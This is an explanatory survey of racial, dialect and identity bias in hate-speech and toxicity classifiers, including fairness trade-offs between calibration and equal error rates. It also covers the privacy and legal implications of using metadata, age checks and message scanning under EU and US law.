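In African American English (AAE), "I saw his ass yesterday" means the same as "I saw him yesterday". When Sap, Card and colleagues tested both sentences for *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Perspective gave the first a toxicity score of 95 percent and the second 6 percent. They also trained a classifier on a dataset of 24,783 tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect with the model by Blodgett and colleagues. Among test tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier flagged as offensive 46.3 percent of those in AAE and 9.0 percent of those in white-aligned English, the language typical of areas with many white residents. On a second dataset, the corresponding rates for the label "abusive" were 26.0 and 4.5 percent.

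Overall accuracy did not show this. On the first dataset, it was higher for AAE (94.3 percent) than for white-aligned English (87.5 percent), probably because annotators had labelled most of the AAE tweets offensive and the classifier reproduced those labels.

To find out whether the labels themselves were biased, Sap and colleagues asked three groups of crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and the researchers encouraged the third to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in AAE.

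| Information given to workers | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Every difference from the first row is statistically significant except the one between 26.9 and 23.2 percent. Information about the author can therefore affect a classifier through its labels, even if the classifier never receives that information. It's less certain that the new labels were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

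Hiring more Black annotators might not solve the problem. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), the annotators' own race had no effect on how they rated posts in AAE, but their score on a scale of racist beliefs did. Group membership mattered more in Suvarna and colleagues' collection of posts about identity groups. Members of the group being discussed and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of those posts, and the outsiders chose "toxic" more often.

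*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of tweets. Slurs alone don't explain it, because the classifiers were still more likely to flag tweets in AAE when all the tweets compared contained the same reclaimed slur.

More recent tests find that the bias persists in some systems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) reports that toxic-bert scored AAE text 1.8 times as toxic on average as standard English text. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested safety filters for image generators with prompts in five English dialects. One system, PromptGuard, wrongly intervened on 43.6 percent of harmless prompts in AAE, 23.4 percentage points more than for standard English. With another system, SLD, the rate was below 1 percent for both dialects. The size of the bias evidently depends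 a great deal on the system, so a platform can't rely on a figure measured on another one.

Developers can also try to make a classifier rely less on dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) describes a training method that reduces the information about dialect inside the model. The method cut the false positive rate for AAE by 2.2 to 3.2 percent, a small improvement given that the rate can be as high as 46 percent. A model trained this way may stop treating AAE as a sign of toxicity, but it still lacks information about what words mean in AAE.

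### Reclaimed slurs

A better text model could learn the meaning of a dialect, because the dialect is visible in the wording. Reclaimed slurs are harder, since a member of the targeted group and an outsider can write the same sentence.

*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted eight LGBTQ+ slurs into each. Six transgender or non-binary annotators rated 15.5 percent of the resulting posts as harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4 percent if the author was an outsider. Part of this difference comes from the annotators' instructions, because most of the criteria for harm, such as attacking a minority or using a slur pejoratively, applied only to outsiders.

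The researchers then tested three older language models. Without information about the author, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.97 on posts by group members. If 15.5 percent of those posts were harmful, it wrongly flagged about four in five of the harmless ones. Adding the sentence "An ingroup member wrote the following post" raised GPT-3.5's F1 from about 0.30 to 0.39 but hardly changed the results for Llama 2 and Mistral.

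Including four worked examples with explanations in the prompt, along with the author's identity, reduced false positives more. The implied false positive rate fell from about 80 to under 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and from about 70 to just over 20 percent for Llama 2. Recall also fell, from 0.90 to 0.78 for Llama 2, and Mistral's F1 dropped to 0.30. Dorn and colleagues did not test the examples without the author's identity, so the improvement may have come mostly from the examples.

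They also report that the models did worst on posts whose wording showed that a group member had written them, with an F1 of at most 0.24. Much of this is because so few of the posts were harmful, only about 15 of 464 as the recall figures suggest. GPT-3.5's implied false positive rate on these posts was around 60 percent, lower than on posts by group members in general, so it may have picked up some of the clues in the wording.

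Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had Black, LGBTQIA+ and female annotators judge 300 posts, each containing a slur that some members of their community have reclaimed. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report the post if its author belonged to the community, and whether they would if the author was an outsider. The researchers compared the share of "yes" answers with Perspective's score. For the n-word, the two differed by an average of 0.42 if the author was Black and 0.14 if not, so Perspective's scores were much closer to what the annotators wanted for posts by outsiders.

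Knowing that the author is a member would not settle every case, because members disagree about what is acceptable. The annotators' agreement was between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the community, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1. Each slur had only six to nine annotators, recruited through networks for AI researchers, so they may not be typical. Perspective also made some mistakes that had nothing to do with the author. It gave a high score to a joke about smoking 20 cigarettes at once, because the joke used a British slang word for cigarettes that is also an anti-gay slur.

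Newer systems have not clearly improved on this. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used the same posts to test eight language models and moderation systems, including GPT-4o and ShieldGemma. For the n-word, nearly all agreed with the annotators less often than expected by chance. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. When the researchers told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its F1 at identifying reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its scores for derogatory uses fell, so it had mainly become more lenient.

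The comparison put the models at a disadvantage. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, but the text added to the models' prompts contained definitions and not the author's identity. The test therefore shows that definitions are not enough, but it leaves open whether telling the models the author's identity would have helped.

Author identity can clearly change how people judge a slur, but a competition entry that used an estimate of it, *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026), showed no measurable gain. A language model estimated from each tweet and its author's profile text how likely the author was to be LGBTQ+, and the researchers combined what a second model learned from these estimates with a hate speech classifier. The results on Italian and Spanish tweets were statistically comparable to those of a BERT baseline.

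### Network data and African-American users

For network data, the best evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues, who classified Twitter users rather than messages. To identify African-American users, they applied Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model to users' tweets, selected 168 people with a high average score and removed 32 after checking by hand. Of the remaining 136, annotators had labelled 8 as hateful and 128 as harmless.

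| Model | African-American users wrongly flagged | False positive rate, African-American users | False positive rate, other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network with text and user data | 26 | 20.3% | 14.8% |
| The same with network measures | 13 | 10.2% | 10.5% |
| GraphSAGE, maximum over neighbours | 5 | 3.9% | 15.7% |
| GraphSAGE, learned weights | 1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| GraphSAGE, average over neighbours | 0 | 0.0% | 11.1% |

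Adding hand-made network measures halved the number of African-American users wrongly flagged, and the best version of GraphSAGE wrongly flagged none. But two of the three GraphSAGE versions wrongly flagged slightly more of the other users than the model without network data did.

The first row is only weak evidence of bias. The model flagged 26 of the 128, and would have flagged 19 at the other users' rate of 14.8 percent. Chance alone could produce that difference. The fall from 26 to zero is too large to be due to chance, but with such a small group the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. The group also leaves out African Americans who tweet in standard English, and they are included with the other users.

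The best model also appears to have missed every African-American user whom annotators had labelled hateful. Its accuracy in this group was 94.2 percent, or about 8 errors among 136 users. None was a false positive, so all 8 must have been hateful users it missed. By the same calculation, the model without network data missed none of these 8 users, and the model with hand-made network measures missed 6. Adding network data therefore removed correct flags as well as wrong ones, and the best model flagged no African-American users.

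This matters less than it would if the labels were accurate, because Ahmed and colleagues found that half of the eight users were not hateful. The annotators had apparently mistaken ordinary features of AAE for hate. But one of the other four had posted anti-LGBT hate, and Twitter had suspended the account. The model's false positive rate of zero would not have helped the people that user attacked.

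A low false positive rate can mean that a classifier doesn't work for a group. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) report an extreme case in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, which tested a list of offensive words on sentences in eleven languages. The list flagged none of the harmless Hindi sentences, the best result for any language, but it also missed all the implicit hate in Hindi. The sentences were in Latin letters and the list was in Hindi script, so nothing could match.

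### Guilt by association

Network data can also lead a classifier to flag harmless users. The best GraphSAGE model wrongly flagged 492 of the 4,428 harmless users in the dataset. More than half of those 492 had hateful neighbours in the retweet network, compared with 3 percent of the harmless users it cleared. These figures imply that the model flagged about two in three harmless users with hateful neighbours, but only about 6 percent of those without.

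The neighbours may be only part of the reason these users were wrongly flagged. The wrongly flagged users also used about 16 percent more words from lists of hateful terms than the correctly cleared ones, and their tweets were even more negative in tone than those of hateful users. When Ahmed and colleagues read the tweets of 20 wrongly flagged users, they judged that five were hateful and had been mislabelled. To isolate the effect of the network, researchers would have to give the model the same tweets with different neighbours, much as Mosca and colleagues assigned one tweet to different authors.

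A retweet is poor evidence of hatred, because a journalist who covers extremism or an activist who shares abuse to condemn it can have the same network links as a supporter. Users also can't correct their network as easily as their own behaviour, because a link counts against them only once the other person posts hate, which may happen years later.

With the best model, the gap between the two groups also reversed, to 0 percent for African-American users and 11.1 percent for others. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their own criterion requires roughly equal rates. They defend the difference on moral grounds, arguing that hate detection has long suppressed African-American users' speech. Even if one accepts that argument, it still matters how many hateful users the model catches in each group.

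### How adding age can create a gap

Metadata can create a gap between groups even if all the records are correct and the classifier becomes more accurate. Suppose teenagers and adults each send 1,000 messages, and 100 in each group are ambiguous. Of these ambiguous messages, 60 of the teenagers' and 30 of the adults' are toxic. All other messages are harmless, and the classifier classifies them correctly. The platform flags every message with a score above 50 percent.

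Without age, all 200 ambiguous messages score 45 percent, since 90 of them are toxic. The platform flags none and misses all 90. With age, the teenagers' ambiguous messages score 60 percent and the adults' score 30 percent, so the platform flags all of the teenagers' ambiguous messages and none of the adults'.

| | Teenagers, without age | Adults, without age | Teenagers, with age | Adults, with age |
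|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic messages caught | 0 of 60 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 | 0 of 30 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 0 of 940 | 0 of 970 | 40 of 940 | 0 of 970 |
| Total errors | 60 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

Adding age cuts errors from 90 to 70, but it raises the false positive rate for teenagers from 0 to 4.3 percent, while the rate for adults stays at 0. The classifier flags 40 teenagers for harmless messages because other teenagers sent toxic ones.

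Teenagers as a group may still benefit, because most of the 60 toxic messages the platform now catches were probably addressed to other teenagers. People who receive toxic messages from adults gain nothing. An evaluation needs both false positive rates, which show how using age harmed teenagers, and recall, which shows how it may have helped them.

### Why equal error rates and accurate scores conflict

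The scores with age in this example are calibrated for each group. In other words, 60 percent of the teenagers' messages that score 60 percent are toxic, and 30 percent of the adults' messages that score 30 percent are. The score of 45 percent without age was too low for teenagers and too high for adults. Ideally, a platform would have calibrated scores and equal false positive rates. When base rates differ, it generally can't have both, because the error rates depend on each other:

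false positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 64 percent for both groups. If 6 percent of the teenagers' messages and 3 percent of the adults' are toxic, as in the example, its false positive rate is 2.9 percent for teenagers and 1.4 percent for adults. A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but a harmless message is about twice as likely to be flagged if a teenager sent it.

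The conflict does not depend on a particular threshold. Calibrated scores have an average equal to the group's base rate, so

base rate = base rate × average score of toxic messages + (1 − base rate) × average score of harmless messages

which can be rearranged as

base rate / (1 − base rate) = average score of harmless messages / (1 − average score of toxic messages)

Both averages on the right can be the same for teenagers and adults only if the two groups have the same base rate or the classifier is perfect, giving every toxic message a score of 1 and every harmless one a score of 0. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan on this incompatibility.

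A platform can still equalise false positive rates if it accepts more errors overall. In the example, it could stop flagging the teenagers' ambiguous messages, which would spare 40 harmless messages but let 60 toxic ones through. Or it could keep flagging them and also flag a random 59 percent of the adults' ambiguous messages. The false positive rate would then be 4.3 percent for both groups, but the platform would make about 94 errors, more than if it didn't use age at all.

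A relationship feature would help more than either adjustment if it could separate toxic from harmless messages within each age group. The groups' false positive rates might still differ, but the classifier would wrongly flag fewer people in both.

In practice, methods meant to make classifiers fairer can also improve one measure of fairness while worsening another. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested several methods on BERT and the newer language model Qwen3, and none improved every measure. One method adds copies of the training comments that mention a different group. With this method, BERT's predictions changed much less when the researchers swapped one race for another in a comment. But the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people grew from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the gap in missed toxic comments from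 10.0 to 18.5.

These gaps concern the people a comment mentions, not the people who write it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) also reports gaps of this kind. Changing only the group named in a hateful sentence reversed some models' classifications, including for 10.5 percent of the sentence templates with Hy4 and 0.9 percent with MiniMax. Such tests are easy to build because they need no information about authors, but without that information they can't show which authors a classifier wrongly flags.

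### Correcting an error or judging people by their group

People disagree about whether a classifier should ever use a trait such as race, age or sexual orientation. Ahmed and colleagues describe two kinds of unfairness that help explain why. Disparate treatment means the trait influences the decision. Disparate impact means the decisions fall more heavily on one group, whether or not the trait was an input. A text classifier that flags five times as many harmless tweets in African American English has a disparate impact, and giving it the author's race to correct this would be disparate treatment.

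Supporters can argue that leaving out a trait such as the author's race is not neutral. Perspective's scores for the n-word fit an author who isn't Black, so a Black author who uses the word among friends is scored as if someone who isn't Black had written it. On this view, the trait is evidence of what the author meant, as it is for a human reader.

The opposing argument is that people should answer for their own messages, not for the average behaviour of their group. The teenagers in the example who sent harmless messages behaved no differently from the adults who did. The teenagers can't change their age, and no apology or change of behaviour would lower their scores. A rule that seems acceptable for age looks much worse when the same calculation is applied to Black and white users.

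Using a trait to interpret particular words is easier to defend than using it to raise the score of everything a group writes. In a logistic regression, a developer can allow only the first use by keeping the weights for word-group pairs and setting the group's own weight to zero. A platform could also let a trait lower scores but never raise them. For the two age groups, that would bring back all 90 errors, so the platform would let through 60 more toxic messages to avoid flagging 40 harmless ones.

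A classifier that lowers toxicity scores when group members use a slur can miss abuse within the group. Dorn and colleagues' annotators rated 15.5 percent of the posts by group members as harmful, even under criteria that mostly applied to outsiders, and especially where the author used the slur for someone else. If the classifier always treated the slur as friendly, it would give less protection to a gay teenager whom another gay teenager bullies. The platform also has to know who is a member. Anyone can put a rainbow flag in a profile, and some members would rather not reveal that they belong to the group.

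Estimating a personal trait from someone's writing, instead of asking them, still raises a moral question. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that dialect detection can serve as a proxy for race.

### Measuring the gap without using the trait

A platform can use an author's trait, such as race, to check a classifier without giving the classifier that trait as an input. This avoids disparate treatment in individual decisions and can still reveal disparate impact. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias*, built a dataset for this purpose. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial sentences in one language, without information about real authors. The dataset contains hate speech data from Twitter in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish, with each author's estimated age, country,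 gender and race. Random errors in these estimates make any gap between groups look smaller.

When a platform compares many groups, small samples can make error rates look different when they are the same. Sabadin and colleagues, who all work for or advise a company that develops moderation software, simulated ten groups with the same true error rate of 10 percent. With 100 messages per group, the measured rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 9.2 percentage points by chance. At that true error rate, a platform needs about 200 messages per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one group's error rate is 10 points higher, and about 800 to detect a 5-point difference.

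These numbers apply separately to harmless and toxic messages, and toxic messages are much harder to find. If 2 percent of a group's messages are toxic, a random sample needs about 10,000 messages to include 200 toxic ones.

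## What does it cost in privacy, and what does the law allow?

A platform that uses age or ethnicity only to check its classifier for unequal errors must still ask users for that information, reuse data it already has, or infer it. Some of the data also describe the recipient and other contacts, and all of the data create records that thieves can steal and courts can demand.

### Identity documents and face scans

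In October 2025 Discord, a chat platform, disclosed that an intruder had got into its customer-support data. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says about 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed, which an outside company had used to review appeals about age. The intruder may also have obtained names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

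The extent of the theft is disputed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million document photos, according to SecurityWeek. Discord blamed a contractor, 5CA. Proton, which sells encrypted email, reports that 5CA denied that it had been hacked or had handled identity documents for Discord, but admitted that human error might have played a part.

Inaccurate age checks reduce privacy, partly because of appeals. When software misjudges more faces, more people have to send a document. If a site for adults used the Yoti algorithm described earlier and asked everyone who looked younger than 25 for a document, it would collect about 92,000 documents per million adult users.

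Users also can't easily check what happens to their data. Discord said in February 2026 that its partners delete identity documents quickly, in most cases immediately. But *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to an archived help page for some British users, Persona, an age-check company that Roblox also uses, would store their information for up to seven days. Persona's chief executive said the company had deleted the data immediately. Researchers had also found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible. The files showed that it offers 269 kinds of checks, including comparing faces with watchlists. The chief executive replied that the files were ordinary website code and that no client needs every check.

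### Reuse and inference

Reusing data means users don't have to provide more, but they may have supplied it for a very different purpose. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the US government accused it of targeting ads using phone numbers and email addresses that people had given to secure their accounts. A relationship feature could raise the same objection, because someone who uploads an address book to find friends doesn't expect it to affect how strictly the platform filters their messages.

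Discord's newer age system reuses data to infer whether users are adults. It relies on the age of the account, the device and the user's activity, according to the EFF (2026), a US digital rights group. Users it can't classify as adults must scan their face or upload a document to avoid the restrictions on teen accounts. Refusing an inference from ordinary activity is much harder than refusing to upload a passport.

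Some inferences are dangerous in themselves. If a classifier estimates whether authors are gay to interpret reclaimed slurs, the platform then has a list of users who are probably gay, including some who have told nobody. A wrong estimate could be as harmful as a correct one if it leaked in a place where people attack gay men.

### Recipients and contacts

A relationship feature describes two people, and perhaps only one of them has agreed to its use. The best-known case of data spreading through contacts is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained Facebook data through a quiz app. About 270,000 people installed the app, but it also collected data about their friends, and Facebook estimated that the firm may have received data on up to 87 million people.

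Graph methods also draw on a user's contacts. With the sampling that Hamilton and colleagues used, the description of one user can depend on 250 accounts two steps away, and most of their owners may never have heard of that user. Research has the same problem, because the 172 young people who donated their Instagram conversations to Ali and colleagues also donated what others had written to them.

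### Records that others can demand

In 2022 police in Nebraska used a warrant to make Meta hand over a 17-year-old's Facebook messages with her mother, and prosecutors used the messages in a case about an illegal abortion. A company can only hand over data it has stored, but a classifier that uses metadata may lead it to create and store more, such as an estimated age, a measure of how close two people are, or years of toxicity scores. A jury that doesn't know how often such scores are wrong might see a score of 0.9 on an old joke as evidence of a violent character.

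### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets companies collect personal data only for specified purposes. Article 5 also requires the data to be "limited to what is necessary" for those purposes, a principle known as data minimisation. Detection experiments therefore matter legally, because a platform can hardly call an input necessary if it doesn't improve detection. Given Unsvåg and Gambäck's results, a platform would find it difficult to justify using the author's gender, but easier to justify using the four follower categories that Radfar and colleagues used.

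Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of special categories of data, including those that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation. A company needs explicit consent or one of a few other exceptions to use them. Age and gender are not on the list. Biometric data are on it when a company uses them to identify someone, so matching a selfie to a passport counts, but estimating an age from a face probably doesn't.

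Data can also belong to a special category if it reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Lithuanian law that made officials' declarations of interests public, including their partners' names. The court held that a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation and is protected when it does. By that reasoning, a record that two men are a couple belongs to a special category, and a dialect score probably does too if the platform uses it to estimate ethnicity.

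Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if these have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include explicit consent. Deleting one rude comment is probably not significant enough, but closing an account on which someone's income depends may well be. The Court of Justice decided in a 2023 case about credit scores that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if another company relies heavily on the result. The same could apply to a moderation service whose customers automatically suspend everyone who scores above a threshold.

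### Children and age checks

Article 28 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. It also bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows with reasonable certainty that the user is a minor, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. These duties do not oblige a platform to process additional personal data to establish whether someone is a minor, but this limit does not forbid age checks that the GDPR allows. Article 28 largely doesn't apply to private messaging services because the DSA does not count them as online platforms.

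The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on the protection of minors* (2025) announced guidance on complying with Article 28(1) of the Digital Services Act, covering risks that include grooming and cyberbullying. Platforms should assess whether an age check is proportionate or whether a less intrusive measure would protect minors equally well, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Analysis of the Guidelines to Article 28.1 of the Digital Services Act* (2025). The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark for compliance, according to the National Law Review's *European Commission Issues Guidelines on the Protection of Minors* (2025). A platform that relies on its exemption from collecting more data may therefore still have to show that its other measures work. The legal scholar Stalla-Bourdillon argues in *The Commission’s approach to age assurance*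 that the guidelines overstate how proportionate age checks are and sideline data protection.

In the US, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 requires services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act, added biometric identifiers such as face templates to the definition of personal information. It also banned services from keeping children's data indefinitely. Most of the teenagers in the bullying studies are too old for the Act to cover.

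The US Act applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know a user is under 13. A general platform that estimates ages to improve its toxicity classifier may learn that some users are 11, and it then needs their parents' consent. This gives the platform an incentive not to estimate ages, since it can avoid the duty that way.

### Scanning private messages in the EU

A classifier that uses metadata instead of text is still subject to European law on private messages. The ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of messages' content and traffic data, which include who wrote to whom and when. A messaging service generally needs the consent of the users concerned to monitor either.

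The law makes a temporary exception for detecting child sexual abuse. According to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), some providers scan images and text, or use classifiers on traffic data. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo currently scan under this exception, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026). The exception covers abuse images and grooming, but not bullying or hate speech, so a provider can't rely on it to run a general toxicity classifier on private chats.

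The conditions in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026) are strict:

- Software that looks for grooming may use only relevant key indicators and objective risk factors, such as an age difference and the likely involvement of a child.
- A person must confirm suspected grooming before the provider reports it.
- Providers must publish their false positive rates and may store data on a suspected case for at most 12 months.
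- Software that scans text must detect patterns of possible abuse without being able to deduce what the messages say.

Under the first condition, metadata serves as a safeguard, because an age difference gives the provider a reason to suspect some conversations and leave others alone. The last condition seems hard for modern language models to meet, because they detect grooming by representing what the messages mean.

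The legal basis has also been unstable. The previous exception expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reports that the head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about the effect on investigations. In July, Parliament voted to exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied", as quoted in the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026). With this encryption, only the devices of the people in the conversation can decrypt the messages. The Council accepted the change, and the exception now runs until 3 April 2028, according to CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*.

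Permanent rules are still under negotiation, and what should be the final meeting is planned for 8 December 2026. At least nine governments want providers to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A coalition of child rights advocates also wants a permanent legal basis that includes grooming. The Commission says reports of grooming have risen twelvefold in three years.

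Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that Parliament insists on searches that target individual users, have a judge's approval and cover only known material. Under that position, voluntary scanning would no longer use age differences, because software finds known images by comparing files, which requires no information about the sender. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, argues that the courts would strike down any law that permitted mass surveillance.

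The negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent rules, but a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would remove these messages' explicit protection from voluntary scanning. According to Reuter, the German Bar Association warns that providers could then scan messages on people's phones before encryption. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plans, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning. If the talks fail, the temporary exception remains in force.

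### Is metadata analysis more private?

Platforms still have metadata when encryption hides the text, so researchers present metadata analysis as a way to find abuse without reading messages. Drexel University's *Machine Learning Can Help to Flag Risky Messages on Instagram* describes the work of Ali and colleagues this way, and notes that some of the metadata they used would still be available under encryption. The number of images sent might not be available.

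The objection to using metadata is that it can be as revealing as the messages. Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell showed this in *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (2016), using records of 823 volunteers' calls and texts but not their content. One volunteer had received a long call from a cardiology group and made short calls to a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred a heart rhythm disorder and confirmed it from public sources. A record that a teenager messaged a helpline for gay youth at two in the morning would be similarly easy to interpret.

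Encryption also makes a metadata classifier's errors harder to correct. Ali and colleagues' classifier wrongly flagged 22 percent of safe conversations, and under encryption no moderator could read the flagged conversations to find the mistakes. The platform could still ask the recipient, but restricting the sender's account because of a flag alone would be hard to defend.

### Instagram's change

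On 8 May 2026, Instagram removed the optional end-to-end encryption it had introduced in 2023. Help Net Security's *Instagram messaging encryption removed, and privacy advocates are pushing back* reports that Instagram's owner, Meta, said very few people had turned it on and advised users who want encryption to switch to WhatsApp. Meta can now access the text, images and voice notes in all direct messages, so it could run any toxicity classifier on them where the law allows.

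Encryption advocates reject Meta's reason. The Global Encryption Coalition (2026), whose steering committee includes Mozilla and the Internet Society, points out that users had to turn on encryption separately for each chat. The coalition accepts that encrypting a complex platform is difficult, but wants Meta to make encryption the default. Sifaoui (2026) adds in *Built to fail* that only some regions had the option and that low use was the predictable result.

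If hardly anyone used encryption, as Meta says, the company could already read nearly all direct messages, and the change gives its classifiers only a few more. Those few may still be disproportionately important, because abusers and people in danger both had reasons to turn encryption on.

Child-safety organisations have long argued that encryption makes abuse harder to detect. Sifaoui calls this a genuine trade-off and cites an internal Meta analysis, which projected that encryption by default could cut the company's reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children by around 65 percent. The projection counts reports rather than children who got help, and it does not show how much abuse Instagram's rarely used encryption option concealed. Gioino (2026), in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted*, reports that TikTok defends never having offered end-to-end encryption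 by saying that its absence makes the platform unattractive to people who want to share illegal material.

Groups that support abuse survivors see risks both in encrypting messages and in leaving them unencrypted. In *The Rollback of Instagram Encryption, and What It Means for Survivor Safety*, the US project Safety Net writes that the rollback may help platforms detect exploitation. But survivors often ask for help in direct messages that they assume are private, and an abuser might use those messages against them in court. Safety Net advises advocates to explain the change and suggest safer channels for sensitive topics, but not to tell survivors to leave Instagram, where many find support.

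### Scoring messages on the phone

One way for a platform to use metadata while exposing less of it is to run the classifier on the recipient's phone, which already has the decrypted messages and the contact list. The app can hide a message or show a warning without sending anything back to the platform. This protects the conversation from the platform and from anyone who breaks into its servers, but not from a controlling partner who has access to the phone.

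Scanning on the device protects privacy only if the app doesn't share the result with anyone else. In a 2021 paper, security researchers argued that such scanning amounts to bulk interception when it is used to find illegal content for others. A warning that only the recipient sees is very different from an automatic report to the police, even if the same classifier produces both.

On-device scoring is less accurate because phones can run only fairly small models. On the teenagers' Instagram messages discussed earlier, toxic-bert, which is small enough for a phone, detected about half as many harassing messages as the far larger Llama 4 Scout. Better small models now exist, so the gap may have narrowed. On-device scoring also can't take into account whether the author has sent the same threat to 50 other people.

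### Coarser data and shorter storage

A classifier rarely needs the most detailed version of a signal. Radfar and colleagues improved detection using four follower categories, without the names or number of mutual friends. A platform could also process metadata in a separate system that passes on only a score. Late fusion reduced performance only slightly in the SpaceOrigin experiment, which suggests that the system that reads the text could work almost as well without the raw metadata.

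The European Commission has released a prototype app that lets people prove their age without giving the platform personal data, according to A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025). But broad age bands leave out some useful information. A platform that knows only that an author is over 18 can't distinguish a 19-year-old who writes to a 17-year-old from a 45-year-old who does.

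Storing identity documents for less time limits the damage from a leak. If a platform receives 1,000 documents a day, a thief who copies the whole store gets 7,000 if each is kept for a week and 365,000 if each is kept for a year. Deleting a document once the platform has recorded the age band does not affect the classifier, but it makes a later appeal harder to check.

Deleting an author's record removes evidence, but a classifier may need only a short record. Schurger-Foy and colleagues predicted toxicity in Call of Duty fairly well using one week of a player's other matches. They did not test longer periods, so it's unclear how much a year of records would add.

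### Adding random errors

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a stored record or a published result can reveal about one person. In its simplest form, the phone deliberately reports the wrong relationship some of the time, so that nobody can be sure whether a particular record is true. For a label with two values, such as friends or strangers,

error rate = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

where e is about 2.718 and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. Anyone who sees the record can change their odds that the two people are friends by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy and more errors.

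The table applies these error rates to the earlier example of mislabelled relationships, in which 60 percent of ambiguous messages between strangers and 30 percent of those between friends were toxic. The last two columns show the corrected score of a message that a text model rates at 50 percent.

| ε | Labels reported wrongly | Observed gap in toxicity | Score if recorded as strangers | Score if recorded as friends |
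|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0% | 30 points | 65% | 34% |
| 3 | 5% | 27 points | 63% | 36% |
| 2 | 12% | 23 points | 61% | 38% |
| 1 | 27% | 14 points | 57% | 43% |

With ε at 3, the classifier keeps most of the benefit, but a record can still change the odds by a factor of 20. Lowering ε to 1 reduces that factor to 2.7, but more than a quarter of friends are then recorded as strangers, and their jokes are scored as if they were between strangers. The phone must also randomize its answer once and reuse it, because the platform could work out the truth by averaging new answers for every message.

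Developers can apply differential privacy to training instead, by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding random noise. This protects the people in the training data but not those whose messages the finished classifier scores. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Accuracy was 98.3 percent without protection, 97 percent with ε at 8 and 90 percent with ε at 0.5. The loss could be larger for toxicity, which is much harder to classify than digits.

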